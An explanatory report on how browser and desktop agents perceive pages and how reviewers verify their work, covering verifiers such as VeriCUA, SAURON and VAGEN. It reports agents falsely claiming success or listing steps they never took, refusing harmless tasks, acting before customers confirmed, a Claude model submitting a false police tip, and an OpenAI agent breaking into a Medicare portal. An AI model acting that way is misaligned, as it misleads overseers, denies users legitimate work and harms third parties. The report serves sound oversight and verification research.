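Agents usually operate web pages through browser automation tools such as Playwright, so they can miss things that any visitor would notice. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that built a copy of the company's chat website, claude.ai, from a list of more than 200 features. At first, they tended to mark features as complete after small tests that didn't show whether the whole feature worked. They did much better once Anthropic gave them Puppeteer, a tool similar to Playwright, and told them to test as a user would. But they couldn't use Puppeteer to see alert dialogs, the small windows that a browser opens on top of a page, so features that relied on these dialogs still tended to have more bugs.

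### Three views of one page

A browser automation tool sends the browser a command, such as to open an address or click at a certain point. The browser carries it out, and the tool collects a description of the page for the agent. Most tools use one or more of three views:

- The Document Object Model (DOM) is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, including each heading, field and button with its text and settings. It also contains elements that no visitor can see.
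- The accessibility tree is a simpler version that browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It gives each element's role, name and state, such as "checkbox, I agree, not ticked", and leaves out most of the layout. Playwright's connection for agents works from this tree, so it also suits models that can't interpret images.
- A screenshot is an image of the part of the page currently on display.

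Suppose a cookie banner covers the "Save draft" button on the charity's rent form. The page also shows last year's grants in a chart on a canvas, an area where a script draws shapes directly.

| Part of the page | DOM | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save draft" button under the banner | Button and its text | Button named "Save draft" | Banner only |
| Chart on the canvas | One canvas element, without the bars | A label, if the developer wrote one | Bars and any printed numbers |
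| Hidden field with the form's version number | Field and its value | Nothing | Nothing |
| Error message further down the page | Full text | Full text | Nothing until someone scrolls |

When a banner covers the button that saves a draft, an agent that uses only the DOM or the accessibility tree could conclude that the button is available, although a visitor with a mouse can't press it. Trying the button may not correct the mistake. If the tool moves the pointer to the button and clicks, the banner receives the click. If the tool runs the button's code directly, the draft saves and the test passes even though the banner is still in the way. Playwright's ordinary click command waits until nothing covers the button and reports an error if the banner stays.

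The agent might also close the cookie banner, which can change the page. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) told an agent to dismiss anything that blocked its way on 445 websites. The agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. If the charity's form breaks only for applicants who refuse cookies, an agent like this would probably miss the fault.

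The canvas chart causes the opposite problem, because only the screenshot shows the bars. Neither the agent nor the reviewer can read exact values from the screenshot unless the chart prints them, so checking the numbers requires the data behind the chart. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent for live websites, lists dense charts and controls that exist only on a canvas among its unsolved problems.

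Agents seem to do best when they can use both code and the screen. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 108 long tasks on a desktop computer. Its average score, with credit for partly finished tasks, was 54.8% when it worked from screenshots and 45.9% when it used only code to read and change files and application data. It scored 61.6% when it worked mainly through code and used screen control where code couldn't reach, which it needed on only 28 tasks. The screenshot system differed in other ways too, so working from screenshots may not fully explain why it scored lower than the combined system.

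Some faults appear in none of the three views. For example, a page may display "Draft saved" after the server has refused the draft, but the browser's network log will show the refusal. MCP Directory's *Chrome DevTools MCP vs Playwright MCP vs Puppeteer* (2026) recommends Google's Chrome DevTools for agents that need network records, performance measurements or the error messages that a page logs for developers.

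### Windows, frames and brief messages

Alert dialogs can also stop an agent, because they freeze the page's scripts until someone responds. If the agent doesn't know about the dialog, its next commands hang or fail with obscure errors. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* describes a fix for the company's own agent software, which now watches for dialogs, reports them to the agent and lets it respond. Playwright and Chrome DevTools also give agents a command for answering dialogs. Whether an agent has the problem that Anthropic found in 2025 therefore now depends mostly on which tool it uses.

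Some automation tools close dialogs before the agent can respond. Suppose the charity adds a "Delete draft" button that opens an "Are you sure?" dialog. The button will look broken if the tool always cancels, and if it always accepts, the agent can't test whether cancelling keeps the draft. The reviewer may not notice either problem, because a screenshot of the page leaves out the dialog. A recording of the whole desktop would include it.

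Some drop-down menus have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the operating system may draw the menu outside the area that the browser captures, so the agent can't see the choices and seems to fail. Anthropic suggests using the keyboard, a script or the DOM. This works well if the agent only needs to fill in a form. But if it is testing the form, setting an applicant's county by script doesn't show that an applicant can choose the county from the menu, only that the form accepts it. A reviewer can check the menu by opening the page in an ordinary browser.

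Browser automation may also be unable to read or operate embedded frames, which display one web page inside another. The charity's form might use one to display another company's postcode lookup. Browsers keep content from different sites apart for security, so a command that runs in the main page can't read or operate the lookup. The tool has to connect to the frame separately, which Nous Research's software now does. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) points out that frames and canvases are very common on real websites but often missing from the simulated sites used to test agents. A high score on simulated sites is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle frames and canvases.

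Agents can also miss messages that appear only briefly. In Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues' *cua-speedrun* (2026), a platform for measuring agent speed, a typical system takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. If the charity's "Draft saved" notice disappears after two seconds, the agent may report that there is no notice.

Taking the screenshot sooner can cause the opposite error. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster system that returned images within 28 milliseconds. In one run, an agent opened a "Save As" window, but the first image didn't show it. The window appeared in the next image, 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between. An agent relying on the first image might have reported that the menu was broken.

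A video would show the brief notice and the late window, so a reviewer with a recording may have better evidence of them than the agent had. It would also show a flickering menu or a stuck animation, which a single image can't. A recording may still miss help text that appears only when the pointer rests on a word. The tools can move the pointer there, but the agent may have no reason to try, and then the recording won't include the text.

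### Dragging, small targets and file pickers

Dragging is unusually hard for small models. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 websites and tested ten openly available agents on the separate skills their tasks required. On average, the agents succeeded at 12.4% of the steps involving dragging and similar gestures, and none succeeded at more than 24%. The average for the next-weakest group of skills was 38.0%.

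Lack of practice may be part of the reason. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues labelled the skills needed in four earlier collections of web tasks, only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. Training one of the small models on short exercises improved every group of skills, including dragging. The ten agents used models far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores don't show how well the best agents of late 2026 can drag. A person reviewing the page can drag without difficulty. An agent may be able to use the arrow keys instead, but that doesn't test whether dragging works.

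Small targets are hard to click because harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them to the model. In Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel-wide checkbox on a very high-resolution screen shrinks to about 5 pixels. An agent that misses it could report that the checkbox doesn't respond. Many Claude models can now zoom in before clicking. A reviewer can also rule out a missed click by trying the checkbox themselves.

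To attach a payslip to a form, an applicant presses a button and chooses a file in a window that belongs to the operating system. Automation tools usually skip this window and give the file straight to the page. The test then shows that the form accepts the payslip, but not that the button opens the window or lets someone on a phone take a photo. Print windows and email programs opened by a link are also outside the page. Only a person or an agent that controls the whole desktop can test these.

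Agents can now also inspect and operate pages in a preview version of Apple's Safari, according to WebKit's *Introducing the Safari MCP server for web developers*. This could help the charity find faults that don't appear in Chrome, but it wouldn't show whether an iPhone's on-screen keyboard covers the "Save draft" button. Someone would have to check that on a phone.

### Logins, CAPTCHAs and blocked browsers

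A browser automation tool can't test a page that the site won't let it open. Sites may require a password, a code sent to a phone, or a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Others block browsers they identify as automated. Unlike a missing dialog, these barriers are not for the agent's developers to fix, because they protect sites from fraud and mass copying.

In February and March 2026, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann opened the home pages of 10,000 popular websites with automated browsers for their paper *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026). Between 6.8% and 15.2% of the sites blocked them, depending on the browser and its settings. More than a fifth of the addresses failed for unrelated reasons, such as connection errors, so the share among working sites was higher. They attributed 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. They used an ordinary automated browser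 in a German data centre, so the rates may differ for an agent on someone's own computer.

Sakib and colleagues tested both agents and conventional automation on 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. The sites refused the agents on 5.3% to 8.1% of landing pages. But on landing pages that volunteers also visited, sites refused agents only slightly more often than people (3.5% versus 3.0%). The study had only 26 volunteers and counted only explicit refusals, not every page that displayed a CAPTCHA.

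A site can admit an automated browser to its landing page but refuse it on later pages. One conventional automated browser, which followed links by fixed rules, was refused on 0.2% of landing pages but 10.4% of the next five pages. The agents' refusal rate did not rise in this way. None of these browsers logged in or bought anything, and barriers are probably more common for agents that do.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%. Anti-bot and verification systems often blocked the agents. The agents also sometimes refused harmless tasks or stopped before the final step. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need an account or permission to use sites that require one.

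Published scores tend to understate these limits, because researchers often remove tasks that agents can't reach. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a check of government ID. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that another benchmark, CAP, removed websites with access barriers so that its tasks could be solved. These exclusions make sense for comparing models, but someone choosing an agent for daily use needs to know about the excluded tasks too.

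Barriers can also lead agents to give wrong answers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents succeeded on average at 89.4% of tasks without barriers and 43.7% of tasks with them. When the requested page was blocked, an agent was supposed to look for a legitimate copy of the same document. If it found only a different version, it could use that but had to tell the user. If it found neither, it had to explain what was blocking it, and ask for help if only the user could open the page. Agents rarely asked for help and often took answers from pages that merely resembled the right one.

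A reviewer may not be able to tell from the answer that an agent couldn't open a page it needed. Suppose the charity's agent can't open the council's page on rent limits and takes the figure from an unofficial copy of last year's page. The agent writes "The limit is £640" in its report, as it might have if it had read the current page. The trace would show which page it used, and a reviewer could open the council's page to check the figure.

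The blocking of AI crawlers has spread quickly. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking them by default in July 2025. Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked ordinary search crawlers. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, so these figures don't measure how many sites also block an agent that opens a page for one user.

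A site may also forbid automated use in its terms without enforcing the rule. An agent could then finish its task, and the reviewer would have to read the terms to learn that automated use was forbidden. The charity can permit automated use of its own site, but not of the council's.

Every alternative to testing the real service leaves something out. One is a stub, which stands in for the service and returns prepared replies. Another is an application interface, which lets programs exchange data with the service without using its web pages.

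| Barrier | Whom it stops | Substitute | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The agent, and any reviewer without an account | A test account with made-up data | Older accounts with unusual data |
| Code sent to a phone | The agent, and any reviewer without the phone | A person who enters the code | Logging in without help |
| CAPTCHA on the charity's own site | The agent and automated reviewers | A test copy of the site without the CAPTCHA | Whether applicants can solve it |
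| Another organisation's site refuses or forbids automation | The agent and automated reviewers | An official application interface, a stub, or a person | With an interface or stub, the pages that people use |

An agent that stays logged in may also miss faults that affect only new visitors. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic highlights Claude Code's in-app browser on the desktop* notes that users can choose whether the browser keeps its sessions. Keeping them saves the agent from logging in each time, but a reviewer can start a fresh session to look for these faults.

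### Live sites change between tests

A live website can change between the agent's test and the reviewer's. Akkil and colleagues found many examples when they audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which have passed. Researchers who moved the dates forward didn't always explain how, and a later date can make a task harder because the agent has to click through more months in a calendar. ESPN's home page shows or hides ice hockey depending on the visitor's location. Some researchers counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while others didn't report how they handled them.

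Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised version of the benchmark with 535 tasks. It specifies the site the agent must use and calculates dates from the day of the test. A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA, and the agent may try again only after an outside problem such as a site outage. OpenAI's 2025 agent Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. But Akkil and colleagues had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the stricter rules.

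An agent can fail a live test without making a mistake. Of the 100 live-site tasks in *WebFovea*, 16 were on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. In 13, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site's. *WebFovea* recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the page that supports it. If the answer no longer matches the live page, a reviewer can use the screenshot to tell whether the site has changed.

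Repeating a test can change the result, because many services limit how often a user can make requests. If the postcode service allows the charity 100 lookups an hour, an agent that tests the form repeatedly could use them all. Later tests would then fail even if the form worked, and if the real site shares the allowance, applicants couldn't use the lookup either. The charity could run its daily tests against a stub and try the real service once a week to check whether its replies have changed.

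## Work done inside applications: the record and the live state

Agents do much of their work without changing code. They edit slides, update customer records, move appointments and change phone settings. Most applications overwrite the old version, so the reviewer has no diff to read.

Suppose the charity asks an agent to close every application in its case database that has been inactive for 90 days, then put the new number of open cases on slide 4 of a presentation for the trustees. The agent replies, "I closed 38 applications and updated slide 4." The reviewer can check that number, but the reply is only the agent's account of what it did.

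The trace is better evidence because it contains the command that the agent sent to the database and the response, "38 rows updated". But all 38 applications may still be open. Databases let a program group its changes into a transaction, which takes effect only if the program confirms it at the end. If the agent never confirmed the transaction, the database discarded the changes when the agent disconnected. The trace of the work on the slide may be even less useful, because it may contain little more than mouse clicks and typed text.

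The screen shows slide 4 with the right number on it, but not whether the agent saved the file or also changed slide 9.

The stored state is the data itself, here the rows in the database and the presentation file on the disk. The reviewer can query the database to count the closed applications and look for any that were active last week. But the query may not show which ones the agent closed and which a caseworker had already closed. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs a copy of the database from before the agent started. Comparing that copy with the current database produces the diff that the application didn't. Sun and colleagues' verifier, VeriCUA, has such a copy of a phone's application data for each run.

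Stored data can't always replace a view of the screen. A presentation file records the position of each text box, but long text can spill out of its box and cover the title. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that is warned about this in its instructions and has to check where the words fall in a PDF of the slides.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, worked out which questions different records can settle. They built a simulated shop with 10,000 products, where a model playing a customer asks an agent for the items on a hidden list. They then considered ten questions about each session:

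- The final cart settles two of them: whether it matches the list exactly, and whether an error is a missing item or an extra one.
- The transcript, including tool calls and their results, settles one: whether the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- The transcript with the hidden list, the product catalogue and the reason the session ended settles seven.
- The remaining three also need a record of when the customer asked for each item, which tool calls would have been appropriate, and how frustrated the customer became.

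Judging from the transcript works badly here partly because the transcript leaves out the shopping list. A reviewer who has only the transcript lacks both the stored state and a standard for judging whether the result is correct, whereas a reviewer of real work normally has the user's request to check against.

### The same model with and without access

Comparing two reviewers often reveals little about the value of access, because they use different models as well as different evidence. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed. They collected 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks, which covered web research, files and databases, and office documents. Each model judged the runs first from the record alone, then with tools for searching the web or inspecting the environment. For the file, database and document tasks, the researchers recreated the environment by repeating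 the agent's recorded actions to reach the same final state.

They scored the verdicts with F1, a common measure that combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of the cases a reviewer flags that really belong in the category of interest, and recall (R) is the share of cases in that category that the reviewer flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both rates are high. On a scale of 0 to 100, access raised GPT-5-mini's average from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains differed a good deal between kinds of work:

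| Work under review | Gain for GPT-5-mini (points) | Gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 31.2 | 24.8 |
| Text documents | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Spreadsheets | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Files and folders | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Postgres databases | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Web research needing many steps | 7.3 | 19.2 |
| Web research needing broad coverage | 5.1 | 8.8 |

Both models gained most on slides and least on Postgres, a database program. This may be because an agent working on a database sends commands and receives replies as text, so its trace already contains much of what a reviewer would look up. A reviewer can learn much less about a finished slide from a list of clicks in the slide editor.

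The pattern varies between models, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained twice as much on many-step web research as on spreadsheets, while GPT-5-mini gained far more on spreadsheets. The samples were also small, with 42 runs for slides and 24 for text documents. In web research, access meant looking up facts rather than inspecting something the agent had changed.

Shi and colleagues found that letting the reviewer look more often helped on every kind of task they tried, especially slides and text documents. Raising its reasoning setting helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at the lowest setting, 76.0 at the middle and 73.8 at the highest.

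The best view to give a reviewer also depended on the type of document. For text documents, screenshots alone worked better than the accessibility tree or the two together. For spreadsheets, using both worked best, perhaps because a reviewer needs the exact contents of the cells as well as their appearance.

These gains apply to stable tasks with clear requirements. Shi and colleagues left out office tasks that ended differently when repeated, for example because of a pop-up window, and those with subjective requirements. They also left out web research with answers that change quickly, such as prices. These exclusions made the test repeatable. But "make the slide look more professional" is a common request, and access to the file wouldn't settle whether the agent had met it. Access also doesn't make up for every difference between models, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools.

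### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

A reviewer with full access still has to decide what to look for and where. VeriCUA shows one way to do this. Suppose a user asks an agent to record one video on an Android phone, and the agent reports that it has finished.

VeriCUA inspects the phone before deciding what to check, because an unfamiliar application may store its data somewhere unexpected. It finds out which applications are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.

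Next, VeriCUA writes a list of requirements based on the request. Its instructions require exact counts, so "one video" means exactly one new video. The requirements must not include details the user never mentioned. If the phone keeps videos in a certain folder, VeriCUA can look there, but it can't fail the agent for saving the video in another sensible place.

VeriCUA then checks each essential requirement on the phone, in two ways where possible, such as listing the files in the video folder and querying the phone's index of media. If the first results are inconclusive, it chooses further checks.

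It sorts the results by how much they can prove. It treats the agent's own claims only as leads, and it separates persistent evidence, such as a file, from volatile evidence, such as the current screen, which may display unsaved text.

Finally, fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One persistent observation is enough to mark a requirement as met, but VeriCUA needs two separate refutations to mark it as unmet. The stricter rule makes sense because a check can easily miss something by looking in the wrong place. The task passes if every essential requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

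Sun and colleagues describe an agent that recorded three clips instead of one and reported success. Two automatic reviewers accepted the run, but VeriCUA, another automatic reviewer, found the three clips in the phone's media index and rejected it. In another case they describe, an agent put a playback queue in the requested order. The other reviewers rejected this run, but VeriCUA read the queue from the application's database and accepted it.

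### False acceptance and abstention

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler reviewers, all using the same model. One saw only the request and the final screenshot. The other wrote a short program to check the result and ran it once, with full access to the machine. The table gives the share of failed runs that each reviewer accepted.

| Environment | Final screenshot | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA decided |
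|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop applications | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The phone test had only 41 failed runs, so its rates are rough. The generated program was little better than the screenshot at avoiding accepting failed runs in the other two environments, and slightly worse on the phone. It could read anything on the machine, but access helps only if the reviewer knows where to look. The program sometimes looked for data in the wrong place because it was written without first inspecting the applications.

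Because VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections, it accepted only 71.3% of the successful desktop runs, compared with 78.1% for the generated program. On scientific software, the figures were 60.0% and 72.5%. The charity could reject fewer successful runs by sending abstentions to a caseworker. When VeriCUA did reach a decision on a desktop run, it agreed with the official result 88.7% of the time.

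VeriCUA rejected about 80% of agents' false claims of success across the three environments. The other two reviewers rejected fewer in each environment. VeriCUA is useful, but if the charity's agent makes ten such claims a month, about two will still get through. Some agents also report steps they never took. Across the eight shopping agents that Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested, between 5.0% and 15.8% of claimed actions had no matching tool call, depending on the agent.

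In another test, Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA on phone tasks, once with access only to the interface and once with access to files and databases as well. With the interface alone, it reached a decision on 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. Adding stored data raised these figures to 82% and 87.9%, while the number of false acceptances stayed at three. VeriCUA abstains when it lacks evidence, so missing data had mostly led it to withhold approval from successful runs rather than accept failed ones. A reviewer that has to answer yes or no might have guessed instead.

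Checking a different kind of evidence helps more than rechecking the same kind. In a harder set of phone runs, the results of three passes over stored data and the interface's structure matched the official result about 81% of the time. Adding a pass with access to images raised this to 87%.

Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on recordings, where it can't query the machine. It agreed with the reference verdict on 94.3% of recorded phone runs, compared with 90.5% when it had access to the phone. On desktop tasks, the figures were 86.3% and 79.5%. The two tests used different runs and different rules, so these gaps don't show that live access makes VeriCUA worse. When the evidence is inconclusive, VeriCUA falls back on a quick first judgment if it has a recording, but abstains if it has live access, which counts as a rejection. The comparison with and without stored data is much better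 evidence about access, because the runs and rules stayed the same.

### The house-fund report

To check process requirements as well as results, Sanayei and colleagues built a verifier called SAURON that reads both the final state and the trace. They explain it with a user who asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent answers, "Done—report updated." Behind this reply are 51 recorded events, and the reviewer has 30 requirements to check. Three of them show why one source isn't enough:

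- The stored savings goal must be $20,000. SAURON finds the goal in the final state and reads the value.
- The Amazon total in the report must match the account data. The report says $1,147, but the trace shows that the agent retrieved a total of $1,832.48. SAURON needs both sources to find the mismatch.
- The agent must consult the user's Chase bank account before reporting the total. The trace shows that it did, and in the right order.

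SAURON first groups requirements that probably depend on the same evidence. An investigator, a model with search tools, then examines small parts of the state and trace, and must cite the location of the evidence for each claim it makes. A separate step checks the claim against that evidence. Exact values are compared mechanically, while claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. In the example, the investigator also claims that the agent emailed the report, and SAURON rejects the claim because the cited source doesn't exist.

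A final check tests whether the confirmed claims support the verdict. SAURON then saves the verdict with a list of its evidence, so a person can verify the $1,832.48 without repeating the whole investigation. Unlike VeriCUA, SAURON never abstains. If it runs out of time or budget, it marks the remaining requirements as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

Sanayei and colleagues compared five reviewers on 100 personal-assistant tasks. People had already judged the tasks' 2,586 requirements. All five reviewers used the same model and saw the agent's reply. F1 here measures how well the reviewers found the unmet requirements.

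| Reviewer | Evidence besides the reply | F1 | Unmet requirements it passed | Met requirements it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 131 | 557 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 43 | 78 |
| Archipelago | State before and after | 0.92 | 60 | 64 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 |
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 21 | 44 |

Access to the state seems to account for most of the improvement over reading the reply. But the reviewers also differ in design, so the table can't show how much each source contributes. Agent-as-a-Judge had both sources and still did worst, probably because it follows a fixed procedure designed for coding tasks.

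Removing the trace from SAURON itself is a fairer test, and it lowered F1 from 0.96 to about 0.81. This drop probably overstates the loss in ordinary work, because about 40% of the test cases were deliberately altered runs or their unaltered counterparts, and many of the alterations were visible only in the trace.

### Why live access can't replace the trace

Suppose two agents save identical house-fund reports. One opened the Chase account before writing down the total, as the user required. The other wrote down the total first, then opened the account to check it. The final state is the same in both cases, so even with unlimited access to it, a reviewer can't tell which agent met the requirement. The reviewer needs a record made while the agent was working. That record could also come from the environment, if the bank logs each time someone views an account.

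A careful shopping agent confirms the size and quantity with the customer before adding an item to the cart. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde found that one model, GPT-OSS 20B, made 15.3% of its additions before the customer had confirmed them. If the customer agreed afterwards, the final cart would look the same as a careful agent's. Timing also matters when judging a search, because an agent that fails to find a lamp in its second reply has done nothing wrong if the customer first mentions the lamp in their ninth message.

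Even without the trace, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.90 on requirements about how the agent worked. Some actions leave evidence in the final state, and a reviewer can guess others from the agent's reply. Guessing works less well when the reply is false or a fault leaves no evidence. Sanayei and colleagues tested this by editing the records of real runs to create 637 pairs, usually one with a fault and one without. Gandalf flagged 52% of the faulty runs, but also 43% of the clean ones. With the full trace, it flagged 74% of the faulty runs and 7% of the clean ones. SAURON flagged 97% and 2%.

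In one group of these tests, a tool reported that it had stored a value, but the researchers had removed the value from the final state. This resembles the charity's database discarding the 38 changes after reporting success. SAURON flagged every faulty run and no clean ones. Gandalf had both the state and the trace, but flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. Archipelago, which compares the state before and after, did as well as SAURON on this fault despite having no trace. A reviewer with both sources can still miss a contradiction between them if it doesn't compare them.

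The team that built SAURON also designed these faults, and all the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in a simulated environment. The faults show which kinds of evidence matter, but not how often such failures happen in real work.

Even with all the evidence, reviewers can disagree about what a requirement means. SAURON and human reviewers disagreed on 65 of the 2,586 requirements, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement. One requirement was that the report give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which SAURON failed and the human reviewers passed. Asking the user would have settled this, but more access to the user's accounts wouldn't.

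### When the reviewer has only a recording

If an agent orders something from an online shop, the user may be able to open the order page, but an outside reviewer can't query the shop's database. The reviewer may have only the screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reviewer can learn from these.

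The Universal Verifier writes its requirements from the request before processing the agent's run, so it can't fit them to the agent's behaviour. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and analyses the most relevant ones. This lets it find a mistake in the middle of a long run, which a reviewer looking only at the last screen would miss. It also checks separately for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

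Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 recorded web tasks that people had judged. It accepted 1% of the failed runs in one part of the collection and 8% in the other. Two older methods using the same model accepted 7% and 10% in the first part, and 26% and 28% in the second. Careful reading of the record can therefore prevent many false acceptances without live access. But the Universal Verifier also rejected 32% of the successful runs in the first part and 31% in the second.

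The low rates of false acceptance don't show that a recording is enough, because the people who provided the correct answers for the second part also judged from recordings. If a shop displayed "Order placed" but never stored the order, they would probably have marked the run as successful, and the study would not have counted the verifier's acceptance as an error. People can also miss visible failures. After reading the verifier's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

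The collection has separate verdicts for the result and for how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full credit for its work, although the user still has no product. Separate verdicts help with improving agents because they distinguish a bad decision from a blocked website. Whether the agent obeyed a process requirement, such as asking before it spends money, is a different question.

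### Looking before touching

Reading a recording takes less effort than operating a machine, so a reviewer with access to both can start with the recording. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called VAGEN that works this way. It first looks at the final screen and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots. It uses the machine itself only as a last resort, by running commands or operating applications with a mouse and keyboard.

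For example, if the task was to buy a book, the last screen may show the order. If it doesn't, an earlier screenshot may show the confirmation. If neither does, VAGEN can open the shop's order page and look for the book.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on the desktop work of two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They removed some of its tools and measured how often it agreed with the benchmark's own checking programs:

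| Version of VAGEN | Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| No use of the live machine | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Live machine, but no commands or code | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Live machine, but no mouse or keyboard | 79.4% | 80.9% |

VAGEN performed worse when it lost either the record or access to the machine, and losing access to the machine had the larger effect. Reviewing from the record alone took about 6 steps on Claude's runs instead of 17.

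Losing the mouse and keyboard also reduced VAGEN's performance more than losing commands and code, which seems to conflict with the large benefit VeriCUA got from files and databases. The difference probably comes from how the two verifiers use the interface. VeriCUA can only look at the screen the agent left open, so it needs stored data to check anything else. VAGEN can open a settings page or a list of orders and read it. A reviewer without access to an application's database may therefore still be able to check the work by opening the right page.

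All these scores depend on the correctness of the answers used for comparison. When people judged Claude's desktop runs, VAGEN's verdicts matched theirs 92.9% of the time, nearly ten points more often than they matched the checking programs' verdicts. The programs had rejected some valid work. Sun and colleagues found the same problem in their desktop test, where about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances were runs that the official program had wrongly marked as failures. VeriCUA's real false acceptance rate there may be much lower than 13.9%, but the other reviewers' rates might fall too, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

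A reviewer who operates an application can also change the evidence. Opening a document may trigger an automatic save, and pressing a button to test it may submit a form. VeriCUA avoids this by using only a fixed list of commands that read data, and it compares the stored data before and after its checks. It reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

VAGEN can click and type, so such changes are harder to rule out. But Cui and colleagues found that most of its checks only read information. When they told VAGEN not to alter important evidence, they could run several reviews on the same machine without restoring the machine each time. A majority vote among these reviews was more accurate than a single review.

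Even reading can have consequences in an application that people are using. Suppose the charity's reviewer opens an applicant's message to check whether the agent replied. The message is then marked as read, so a caseworker who looks only at unread messages may never answer it. If the reviewer opens it in a restored snapshot disconnected from the mail server, the real inbox doesn't change.

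## Actions that take effect outside the sandbox

An agent can open a message in a disconnected snapshot without affecting the charity's real inbox, but it can't answer the applicant from there. Eventually, it has to send a reply from the real account.

When an agent sends a message, buys something, publishes a page, deletes data or repairs a live service, the action takes effect before anyone reviews it, unless someone has arranged for a review first. How much the charity can reverse depends on the action and often on other people. A shop may accept a return but keep the delivery fee. The charity can remove a wrong rent limit from its website within a minute, but an applicant may already have copied it down. It can restore a deleted draft from last night's backup, but not the answers the applicant added this morning.

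These actions also depend on systems that neither the agent nor the reviewer controls. The same order may cost more an hour later, or fail because the shop has sold out.

### Two incidents that came to light months later

An action can also have effects that don't appear in anything the agent hands over. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the model posed in the tip as someone who had seen a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive",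 but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it may have been luck that no detective spent time on it. Someone reviewing the example tasks for quality could have approved them all without realising that one had sent a tip to a real police department.

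In the second incident, OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

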